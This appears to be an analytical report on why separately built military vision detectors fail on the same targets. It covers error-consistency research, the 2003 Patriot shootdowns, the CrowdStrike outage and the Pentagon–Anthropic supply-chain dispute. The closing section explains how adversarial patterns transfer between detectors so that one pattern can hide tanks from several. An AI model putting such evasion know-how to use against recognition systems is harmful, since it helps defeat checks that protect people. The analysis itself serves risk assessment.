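Ukraine's data has some of the variety that would help. The ministry's *Smart weapons* page describes the Brave1 Dataroom as covering different weather, times of day and sensors, including thermal cameras. New footage also keeps arriving in Avengers Labs, which supports the frequent retraining that CSIS described. Militarnyi's *AI Helps Ukrainian Defense Forces Track Thousands of Enemy Targets* reports that retraining on new data improved recognition of tanks hidden in forests, but gives no figures.

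Updates help most with changes at the front where the cameras are. They would quickly add a new Russian decoy to the collection but might never add many civilian timber lorries. If annotators start from boxes drawn by the current model, vehicles that the model misses could stay unlabelled in each new batch. Larger and fresher collections therefore seem likely to reduce joint failures in the war that produced them, but the case is much weaker for an army that buys the resulting models to use elsewhere.

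The only public performance figures for these systems come from the Ukrainian government, which has given two versions of its claim of about 70%. On one page, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence refers to "all enemy targets". Its *Smart weapons* page says more narrowly that the system detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown in Vezha, the video module of DELTA, and takes 2.2 seconds for each piece. The narrower version is easier to believe because software cannot detect a target that no camera has filmed. An earlier announcement, *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, gave only the number of detections, without the number of vehicles the system missed.

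Neither version describes the test. The ministry must have had a count of the equipment in the videos to calculate a percentage. If people made that count by watching the same footage, it would leave out vehicles that both they and the software missed, and the true detection rate would be lower than 70%.

Taken at face value, the claim means the system misses three in ten pieces of equipment. Two systems with that miss rate would both miss 9% of the equipment if their errors were independent, and 30% if they always missed the same pieces. The ministry is well placed to measure the real figure, because many companies train on its data and it could test their models on footage it had withheld from all of them.

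## Why independently trained vision models make the same mistakes

Two firms can train their detectors separately and still sell products that miss many of the same tanks. Researchers have measured this overlap in errors mainly on civilian photographs and drawings, and have often found it to be large. But the models they tested were rarely fully independent. Most differed in design or random starting weights but learned from the same photographs, much like products from two vendors that both begin with MS COCO.

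### Sixteen classifiers and ten people

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues introduced κ for comparing vision systems and tried it on 16 image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet. All were convolutional neural networks, the standard design at the time. The classifiers and ten human volunteers sorted the same altered pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as cars, dogs and chairs. The pictures included line drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

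On all three kinds of picture, the networks' errors matched one another more closely than the people's errors did. The closest pair, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, had a κ of 0.793 on the line drawings, although the first has 121 layers and the second has 18. Networks from the same family made more similar errors on average, but those from different families were also very consistent with one another.

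If two detectors had a κ of 0.793 and each missed 10% of tanks, both would miss about 8% (0.01 + 0.793 × 0.09), compared with 1% if their errors were unrelated. The second detector would find only about two of every ten tanks that the first missed.

Real detectors could well share fewer mistakes than these networks did. The value of 0.793 is the highest among 120 pairs and is based on 160 drawings, so luck probably inflated it. Line drawings also look nothing like drone footage. The researchers used unusual pictures because networks and people both got about 96% of ordinary photographs right, which leaves few errors to compare.

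Values of κ are much lower between networks and people than between networks. On cue-conflict images, ResNet-50, a popular classifier, had an average κ of 0.068 with the volunteers, while the volunteers averaged 0.331 with one another. Its κ with CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, was 0.711. Later studies often report only κ between networks and people, and a low value doesn't mean that two networks would fail on different images.

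### Changing how the network learns

The sixteen networks all learned from labelled photographs, so the labels might have made them similar. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested this in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) by comparing 24 such networks with eight self-supervised ones, which learn features without labels. They found that κ between the two groups was as high as κ within each group.

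The two groups still had a lot in common. All eight self-supervised networks used the ResNet-50 design and learned from ImageNet, and the researchers trained the final layer of five of them on ImageNet's labels. The experiment is good evidence that removing labels from pretraining does little to make networks' errors differ if the photographs stay the same.

Even so, networks that fail on the same pictures can give different wrong answers, and κ does not measure this difference. As the researchers added more random noise to the pictures, each network they examined increasingly gave a single answer for all of them. A supervised ResNet-50 favoured "knife", while three self-supervised networks favoured "clock".

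A more radical change in training did lead models to make different mistakes. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned three image generators, Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti, into classifiers. With Imagen and Stable Diffusion, the method adds noise to a test picture, has the generator reconstruct it once for each possible label, and picks the label whose reconstruction is closest to the original. An ordinary, discriminative classifier goes straight from picture to label. On cue-conflict images, the discriminative models made errors similar to one another's, while the generative models' errors grouped with people's.

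This result shows that models' errors can differ widely, but it may not carry over to ordinary scenes. Cue-conflict images separate models that rely on shape from models that rely on texture, and the generators relied almost entirely on shape. When a decision matched either cue, it matched the shape 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 21% for a standard ResNet-50. The generators were also trained on different images, which could explain part of the difference in errors. Running a generator once for every label is slow, which would be a serious problem on a drone's chip.

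### Tests since 2025

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 vision models, including some much newer than the networks of 2020, on photographs with six artificial distortions. The best models matched or beat the best human volunteers overall. The published κ values (0 to 0.4 in the main text, 0.15 to 0.45 in the appendix) compare models only with people, so they don't show whether newer models agree with one another as closely as the 2020 networks did.

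One large model, pretrained on captioned web images, got 64.4% of pictures right when geometric shapes covered much of the scene, but only 24.6% when small patches of other photographs did. A large version of BEiT-v2, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, had the opposite weakness, scoring 11.8% with the shapes and 43.8% with the patches. Two older DenseNet networks both scored about 16% with the shapes and 7% with the patches. These are only averages, but two models with opposite weaknesses seem likely to fail together less often than two with the same weaknesses.

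The recent test closest to military surveillance used an overhead image of farmland, recorded in about 200 narrow wavelength bands. In *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026), Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues trained ten kinds of model, from a random forest to a transformer, to identify 16 types of land cover in the image. All ten models learned from the same training area. The researchers put equal effort into tuning each model and trained it with five random seeds.

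All ten models misclassified the same 1,156 of 39,191 test pixels with every seed. Ten models with independent errors, each wrong half the time, would all be wrong on only about 38. In one set of runs, 83% of the wrong answers on the pixels that every model misclassified were the same mistake, in which models labelled one type of land cover as another. However, neighbouring pixels in a field are nearly identical, so the 1,156 pixels may come from only a few places.

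Agreement between repeated runs of the same model provides a rough upper limit for comparison. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six vision-language models, which answer questions about images, three times each on a path-following task whose answer was a sequence of eight colours. Runs of the same model agreed with κ values of 0.64 to 0.96, and when two runs both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 agreed on line drawings about as closely as runs of GPT-5.4 agreed with each other here (κ = 0.78), though the tasks are very different.

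The table gives the main values, with the joint failure rate that each would imply if both parties were wrong 10% of the time.

| Comparison | Test images | κ | Joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models: DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 | Line drawings | 0.793 | 8.1% |
| Two models: CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | Cue-conflict images | 0.711 | 7.4% |
| One vision-language model, run twice | Path-following | 0.64 to 0.96 | 6.8% to 9.6% |
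| Model and person: ResNet-50 | Cue-conflict images | 0.068 | 1.6% |
| Model and person: Imagen | 17 sets of altered images | 0.31 | 3.8% |
| Model and person: newer models | LAION-C | 0 to 0.45 | 1% to 5% |
| Two people | Cue-conflict images | 0.331 | 4.0% |

None of these values comes from an object detector, which has to locate objects as well as identify them. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes a measure suited to detectors, based on the share of results in each image that all of them get wrong. Armed forces could use it to compare detectors they already own.

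### What language models suggest

Researchers have compared far more language models than vision models. Language models answer written questions, so the evidence from them applies to target recognition only by analogy, but it covers many developers and lets researchers test directly whether the vendor matters.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On HELM, a benchmark where each question has four possible answers, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random from the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

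Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was plausible. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Including weaker models presumably also lowered the vote's accuracy. An army with several detectors could face the same difficulty, since one detector may find a tank that others miss, and operators may not know which to believe.

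More accurate models also seem to make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Chance-corrected similarity (CAPA) rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. If vision models followed the same pattern, two vendors' products would make more similar errors as both improved, though the number of joint failures could still fall.

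### Causes of the overlap

Some images don't contain enough information to tell two classes apart. This seems to be the main problem in the farmland scene, where Faghih and colleagues conclude that the models confuse two types of land cover because the light from them is too similar. If the sensor didn't record a difference, another vendor's network can't recover it, though a different sensor might record it. Shared training data may have added to the problem, since all ten models could have learned to guess whichever class was more common in it.

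In the 2020 results, κ between networks and people was close to zero on both line drawings and cue-conflict images. If missing information had caused the networks' errors, people should have failed on the same pictures, so something about the networks must have made those pictures hard for them.

Wrong labels in a test set can also make models appear to fail together, because every model that recognises a mislabelled object correctly is marked wrong. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) found label errors even in VOC2012, a quality-controlled collection. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) shows examples from MS COCO and Cityscapes, a set of street scenes.

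Mislabelled test images raise κ most when the systems are accurate. Suppose two classifiers have unrelated errors and are each wrong on 2% of images, and 1% of the test labels are wrong. Each classifier will appear to be wrong on about 3% of images, and κ will be about 0.33. If the classifiers were wrong on 10% of images, the same bad labels would produce a κ of only 0.08. Mislabelled images therefore can't account for a κ of 0.7 or more on pictures that networks often get wrong. But two forces that find a high κ between very accurate detectors should first have someone recheck the labels on the images that both got wrong.

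Common training data probably explains more of the overlap. The sixteen networks of 2020 all learned from ImageNet, and so did the self-supervised ones. The farmland models learned from one set of pixels. The eight radar networks described earlier, which all came to rely on the ground around vehicles, learned from MSTAR. In each case the researchers changed the design or the training method and kept the data. This makes shared data the most likely explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not repeat the tests with separate datasets.

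Sharing a training objective can have a similar effect. Most classifiers are trained only to produce the right label, so if texture is enough to identify most objects in the training photographs, many networks will rely on it and then fail on the same cue-conflict images. Training without labels doesn't necessarily prevent this, since most of the self-supervised networks also relied heavily on texture.

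Changing the training images can alter the cues a network uses, even when the training objective stays the same. Jaini and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 trained on images with the kind of noise used in image generators relied on shape in 57% of the relevant decisions, up from 21%. A vendor could make such a change without collecting new photographs, but the network would not necessarily make fewer errors.

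Separately trained models may also converge on similar features because those features are the most useful for recognising things. Goel and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models' internal features become more alike as the models become more capable. If this continues, vendors could end up with similar products without copying anything. This convergence is hard to distinguish from the effect of shared data, because developers who independently collect images from the web will often collect the same ones.

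Convergence was far from complete in 2021. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) combined the features of a ResNet-50 with those of other models, kept only the most varied, and counted how many a simple classifier needed to reach 76% accuracy on ImageNet. The classifier needed 2,304 features when the second model was another ResNet-50 with new random starting weights, 1,392 when it had a different design, and only 512 when it was trained on a different dataset. The models trained on different data had evidently learned much that the ResNet-50 had not.

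### Which differences reduce the overlap

The same researchers provide the best available ranking of training differences by how much they change which images a model gets wrong. They compared their ResNet-50 with models that differed from it and counted the images that only one model in each pair got right. They had 82 models in all, but the main comparisons used only those with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet, so a gap in accuracy can't explain the results.

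Using a new random start reduced the overlap in errors the least. Changing training settings, such as the learning rate, reduced it slightly more. Changing the architecture had a larger effect, and changing the training objective had a larger one still. Training on a different large dataset reduced the overlap the most.

The top two factors, training data and objective, are hard to separate because models trained on other datasets often had a different objective as well, and the pairs whose errors overlapped least tended to differ in both. Only two models differed in objective alone. In the experiment with self-supervised networks, κ was also just as high between models with different objectives as between models with the same one, which suggests that a new objective may do little to reduce shared errors without new data.

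There is better support for ranking the random seed last among the factors that make models differ. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compared models fine-tuned to recognise birds. Average feature similarity was about 0.89 between two models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds, and about 0.80 between models from two different pretraining methods. The study compared features, so the models' errors might not follow the same pattern.

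The table sets the ranking beside the other evidence.

| What differs | Effect in the 2021 ranking | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Smallest | Less effect on features than the pretraining method had (*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*) |
| Training settings | Small | Little direct evidence |
| Architecture | Moderate | High κ between families of network; ten architectures failed on the same pixels (Faghih and colleagues) |
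| Training objective | Large | Mixed: self-supervised networks erred like supervised ones, but generative models did not err like discriminative ones (Jaini and colleagues) |
| Pretraining data | Largest | Models trained on different data had more distinct features (Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues) |

Architecture probably deserves less attention than buyers tend to give it. A vendor can easily advertise a transformer in place of a convolutional network, but the farmland test included both, and they failed on many of the same pixels. Goel and colleagues likewise found that using Mamba, a quite different language model architecture, might not be enough to make errors more varied.

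Models trained in very different ways can be more accurate together than alone. The ResNet-50 was right on 76.5% of ImageNet images, and ALIGN, a model pretrained on captioned web images, was right on 75.5%. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined the two models' answers according to how confident each model was, and reached 83.4%. Combining answers should rarely give the right answer when both models are wrong, so at least one model must have been right on roughly 83% of the images or more, which would put the pair's κ at about 0.6 or lower. Both models could still have been wrong on as many as 17% of the images, compared with about 6% if their errors had been unrelated.

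Models trained on different data also had different strengths. CLIP did better on human-made objects, while the ResNet-50 did better on nature. Adding even a much weaker model could help. A ResNet-50 rose from 76.2% to 77.7% accuracy when combined with a version of CLIP that scored 63.3%. In another test, combining a model that was 82.9% accurate with models that were all below 78% raised accuracy to 86.7%. An army choosing a second detector might therefore do better with one trained on different data, even if another candidate is slightly more accurate.

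The medical tests by Choi and colleagues suggested that different pretraining data may not prevent shared errors if both models are then fine-tuned on the same images. Two vendors that start from different public models but fine-tune on the same Ukrainian footage could still make many of the same errors.

### What a second vendor adds

Using models from different companies seems to do little by itself to prevent shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimated that, with accuracy held constant, coming from the same company raised two language models' rate of identical wrong answers by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Sharing an architecture added another 8 points on the leaderboard, the only dataset with that information. On HELM, an average pair of models from different companies still had a rate of about 60%, so avoiding a common supplier would have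 removed only a small part of the agreement.

Models from different companies can also be closely related. On HELM, a Google model and one from Writer, another firm, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the models. Whatever the explanation, choosing both would have given a buyer almost no variety.

Suppose an army has a detector that misses 10% of tanks, and buys an equally accurate one from a second firm. If the detectors differ mainly in architecture, a κ of 0.6 to 0.8 seems plausible from the civilian evidence, though nobody has measured it for military products. In that case, 6% to 8% of all tanks would escape both detectors, and the second would find only two to four of every ten that the first missed. It would find about six of the ten if different training data and a different sensor brought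 κ down to 0.3, and nine if the errors were unrelated.

Even two in ten could justify the price, because a missed tank can do serious harm. But the army could get more from the same money by asking the second firm which images it used for pretraining and fine-tuning, and by running both products on its own unpublished footage before signing the contract. If there is time, a person examining the raw video may also be a better check than a second network. The κ between people and networks was only about 0.07 on cue-conflict images, although a distant tank under a net might be as hard for people to see as it is for the software.

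## How a shared error becomes a joint failure in the field

Two detectors can share a fault for years without causing joint harm. That harm occurs only if both forces meet a scene that triggers the fault and then either act on the wrong result or fail to act because their detector missed a target. Differences in terrain, equipment, settings or human judgement can prevent this, so a high κ on shared test images doesn't by itself mean that two forces will often fail together in war.

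### From one wrong label to two wrong strikes

Suppose two allied armies use the same detector, and it labels white vans with ladders on the roof as armoured personnel carriers. One army's drone films such a van and the army attacks it. The two armies will rarely film the same van, so the other army will repeat the mistake only if it comes across similar vans, which it probably won't if it is guarding an empty stretch of desert.

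Weather can give many units similar scenes at once. In 2024 Maven's algorithms reportedly identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time in good weather but only 30% in snow, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026). If two brigades had detectors this accurate, with unrelated errors, they would both get the same tank wrong 16% of the time in good weather and 49% in snow. Snow along a whole front would therefore increase joint failures between brigades there, even if they shared no software, but would not affect a brigade fighting somewhere warmer.

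For both armies to make the same mistake, their sensors must also show the van in a similar way. If the detector mistakes the ladder for a gun barrel only when the camera looks straight down, an army with cameras on masts might never make the error. An army using thermal cameras might avoid it too, because a ladder at air temperature hardly shows. Allies that fly the same drone at the same height don't have these differences to protect them.

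If the van gets a middling score, armies with different thresholds can also treat it differently. But a score of 0.97 will pass any threshold an army is likely to choose. The errors most likely to affect both armies are therefore those with high scores, which operators also have least reason to doubt.

Finally, both armies have to be running a version of the software that contains the fault. If only one has installed a recent update, their errors on borderline cases may differ. But errors caused by a gap in the training data could persist through many versions, so running different versions protects less against joint failure than using different sensors.

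Suppose the first army has attacked a van by mistake, and each of these four conditions holds for the second army 80% of the time. If the second army's reviewers let 80% of such labels through, it will make the same mistake about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). This assumes that the conditions are independent, which is unlikely for close allies. Armies in one campaign face the same terrain and weather, often have similar drones and may copy each other's settings, so the conditions tend to hold or fail together.

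A missed tank has one obstacle fewer than a mislabelled van, because reviewers have no box to reject.

### Reviewers who see the same label

In both armies, a person is supposed to check the label before anyone fires. Even though the two reviewers are in different countries, they may rely on much of the same information, so their checks may not be fully independent.

Suppose an officer thinks a distant vehicle is equally likely to be a personnel carrier or a minivan. Her detector is nine times as likely to report "personnel carrier" when the vehicle is one as when it's a minivan. After one such report, the odds are 9 to 1, or 90%. If an ally's unrelated detector with the same accuracy reports the same thing, the odds rise to 81 to 1, or almost 99%. But if the ally runs the same model on a similar image, the probability should stay near 90%. An officer who doesn't know that the two detectors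 run the same model will think she has about a 1% chance of attacking a minivan when the real chance is about 10%.

A reviewer could add information by studying the raw video, since analysts seem able to see things that the software misses. Kane and Chaudhry report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that in tests by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, analysts identified 84% of objects correctly and Maven 60%. But those figures don't measure how often analysts would reject a wrong label from Maven once they had seen it.

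People often accept such labels too easily. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that operators check less when a system combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation, and that they are more likely to accept a recommendation that fits their expectations. Allied officers who have read the same intelligence will probably have similar expectations, so they may accept the same wrong labels even if they never speak to each other.

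Recent experiments with language models suggest the same. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* describes a January 2026 Wharton business school study in which users spent less and less time checking a model's answers. They sometimes relied on answers they knew were wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". The article also covers an Air Force Research Laboratory paper which found that language models can make their users' reasoning more alike. These studies concern written answers, and a box drawn around a vehicle may be easier to check than a fluent paragraph.

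Time pressure makes careful checking harder. In the first 24 hours of the American air campaign against Iran in 2026, Maven Smart System helped generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. At that pace, giving each decision three minutes of one person's attention would take 50 people working without a break.

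The best-known account of hurried review comes from Gaza. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged about 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers put its error rate at 10%, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly flagged, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account. Lavender worked from data about people and did not recognise vehicles in images, so the case provides evidence about reviewers but little about detectors.

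Human review does sometimes catch errors. Probasco found that Maven's users noticed when a change in the weather made an algorithm worse. An operator has much less warning of an error when the system shows a single confident label on a clear day.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting process. More reviews would help if the reviewers had different evidence, but five people looking at the same label and score could all make the same mistake. A force could get more from two reviewers if one watched the video with the bounding boxes hidden and recorded a judgement before seeing the label. This would take longer, and would be impractical against a missile that arrives within a minute.

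### The Patriot shootings of 2003

There seems to be no well-documented public case of two forces' AI systems making the same recognition error. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because investigators would need software records from both forces, which governments rarely publish. Even a single error is hard to trace to a model. For example, an American strike on an Iranian school killed 156 people, including 120 children. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases and does not show a discrete AI error.

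The closest well-documented case is older and involves one force. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air and missile defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Patriot used programmed rules to classify what its radar tracked, so it had no neural network that could inherit faults from a shared backbone. Its crews still had to decide quickly whether to believe the software's automatic classifications.

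The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

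The crew also had identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a friendly aircraft answers a coded radio signal. The Tornado did not answer. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The missile battery had also not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. A separate check can stop a recognition error from leading to a strike only if the check is working.

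Other safeguards were missing. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. They had about a minute to decide, and had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

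US Central Command, which directed the American campaign, put more emphasis on the aircraft's equipment. Its investigation found that the IFF failure led Patriot to misidentify the Tornado and that the crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry found eight contributory factors, including the criteria, the rules and the crew's training. The British account seems more useful for preventing another shooting like this, because it explains why the failure of one radio device was enough to cause two deaths.

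The second shooting is closer to a joint failure. On 2 April, a Patriot battery near Karbala mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot.

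The operators made the error in the officer's calculation above by treating matching reports as independent evidence. The batteries had the same type of equipment and were tracking the same jet, so both could easily be wrong for the same reason. Central Command's summary doesn't explain how the operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile, so it doesn't show how much of the agreement came from the software and how much from the first report influencing everyone else.

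John Hawley of the US Army Research Laboratory led a review of human performance in the shootings. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he writes that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft and missiles. The developers did not fully correct the problem, and crew training did not cover it. They had assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors, but nobody had tested this. Crews trained this way could therefore all trust the same faulty classifications.

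Hawley says the crew that fired on the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide, while the British inquiry says they had about a minute. The two figures may measure different parts of the engagement. Either way, the crew had little time to question the software.

Patriot also shows how a very low error rate can produce a large share of wrong strikes. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles. Patriot's two wrong engagements amounted to about one for every 20,000 sorties, but made up 18% of its 11 engagements. The board explained that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft. An army that buys software tuned for one war may have the same problem in another.

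The invasion could have tested whether different forces' systems made the same error. The Defense Science Board counted up to 40 American Patriot units and 22 from four other countries. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists 41 American batteries and 13 from other countries. Both counts show that several forces used the same system in the war, but neither document reports whether the other countries' batteries misclassified friendly aircraft. If their crews saw the same false missiles and held fire, that would suggest that training and rules can stop crews from acting on a shared software error. If their software never produced the false missiles, differences in settings or location might explain why.

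The Army responded partly with software meant to improve identification. Hawley describes a later test of new Patriot software in which simulated shootings of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that led to them, were still far too frequent. He found that training had also gone badly, so the results can't be blamed on the new software alone. But they do show why we shouldn't assume that updating every system will fix a fault they share.

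### Updates that reach every customer at once

Two armies can share a fault for as long as they use the same product. An update can also give both a new fault on the same day.

Suppose a vendor releases one faulty update each year, and it makes detectors unreliable for five days before the vendor withdraws it. If two allied armies use this vendor and install updates immediately, their detectors are unreliable on the same five days. If they use different vendors whose faulty updates come at unrelated times, their detectors are unreliable together on an average of about one day every 15 years (5 × 5 / 365 days a year). Each army still has five days a year with an unreliable detector, but its ally's detector will nearly always be working on those days.

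The best-known case of one software fault making many computers fail together happened outside weapons. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a routine update to Falcon, a program that looks for signs of attack on its customers' computers. The update referred to 21 pieces of input data, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it read memory it shouldn't have and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's review found that the company's automatic check had wrongly passed the update.

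CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks whose only connection was a shared supplier. Staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected, as were Windows computers that were offline while the update was available.

Many CrowdStrike customers had stayed one or two versions behind on the main program as a precaution, but this did not help because the setting did not apply to the small, frequent updates that defined what the program looked for. CrowdStrike later began to release these updates in stages and gave customers more control over them. A military buyer could make a similar mistake by controlling new versions of a detector but letting the vendor change its thresholds or list of target types remotely.

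The case shows how quickly one supplier can cause the same fault in many organisations, but recognition errors could be harder to notice than a crashed computer. A detector that began to label ladder vans as personnel carriers would keep producing neat boxes and plausible confidence scores, and the vendor might not hear of the fault for weeks. Many military systems would also receive updates more slowly. Drones often have no permanent connection to a vendor, and Poland says that Palantir will have no remote access to its version of Maven Smart System.

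Installing updates at different times can prevent a joint failure. If one army installs an update at once and its ally waits two weeks, the ally can avoid any fault the first army finds and reports in that time. But the ally also goes two weeks without an improvement that might help it detect a new decoy. A quicker alternative is for each army to run the update on a fixed set of its own footage and compare the results with the old version's before installing it.

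The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt the most advanced general-purpose models within 30 days of release, according to Kane and Chaudhry. This leaves little time for one office to discover a fault before the others have the same model, although the rule isn't aimed at specialised detectors. The Pentagon also cut the staff of its operational testing office roughly in half in 2025. But authorising software for a government network can still take 12 to 18 months, so adoption may be much less synchronised than the 30-day rule implies.

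Vendors can also send repairs quickly, by the same route that spreads faults. If a vendor finds that its detector mislabels ladder vans, it can correct the error for every customer within days. Armies with separate detectors would each have to find and fix their own errors.

### Losing a shared supplier

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, involves a supplier's withdrawal rather than a wrong answer. The military began using Claude in various operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic wanted the military to promise not to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused.

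On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A contractor with no part in the dispute could therefore lose a component of its product.

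The courts have since reached different conclusions about two designations made under different laws. The California court ruled against one in August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Krumins and Ligon's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

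The government opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had still not decided two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. For now, the Washington ruling leaves contractors that use Claude in government work exposed to legal risk and disruption.

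The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court still found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The same reasoning could apply to almost any vendor that trains and updates a detector, though most vendors would not be in a public dispute with their customer.

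The Pentagon kept using Claude during the Iran war, after the talks had collapsed. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, said on CNBC that it was no longer using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Users therefore seem to have had months to adjust, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had no warning. If a model on a vendor's server shut down abruptly, the disruption could be much greater.

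Claude did not supply Maven's detections, so the case is not evidence about shared recognition errors. If Palantir removed Claude from every version of Maven Smart System, users in several countries could lose the same language functions because of a dispute with one government. Their detectors could keep working, but analysts would have to do more of the reading and sorting themselves.

A replacement already in use would reduce that disruption. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of approved suppliers of advanced AI models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. It did not expand its testing staff and facilities to match, according to Kane and Chaudhry, so a unit that switched suppliers in a hurry might know little about the new model's mistakes.

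## How shared components help an adversary

An enemy can choose the scenes a force's detectors face, which would otherwise be partly a matter of chance. If it learns that two armies' detectors both miss tanks in snow, it can wait for snow before moving its own. If it finds a pattern that hides a tank from both, it can put that pattern on every tank it has. Detectors could therefore fail together much more often in war than in tests on ordinary footage.

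Suppose two unrelated detectors each miss 10% of tanks, so 1% of tanks get past both. The enemy fits 30% of its tanks with a pattern that defeats the first detector 80% of the time. If the pattern defeats the second detector whenever it defeats the first, about 25% of all tanks get past both (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.8). If it defeats the second only one in 20 of the times it defeats the first, about 2% do. A test on ordinary footage would give the same result in both cases. The difference comes from transferability, the tendency of an input crafted to fool one model to fool others.

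### Why one pattern can fool several models

Take a very simple detector that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. For a change of a given size, the one that lowers the score most points directly against the weights. If a second detector has equally large weights that point in a slightly different direction, at an angle θ to the first, then

drop in the second score = drop in the first score × cos θ

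With identical weights, both scores fall by the same amount. When the weight vectors are 60° apart, the second score falls half as far, and at 90° it doesn't fall at all. Neural networks are more complicated, but for small changes to one image they behave roughly like this simple detector. Networks that react to similar features should therefore be vulnerable to similar changes.

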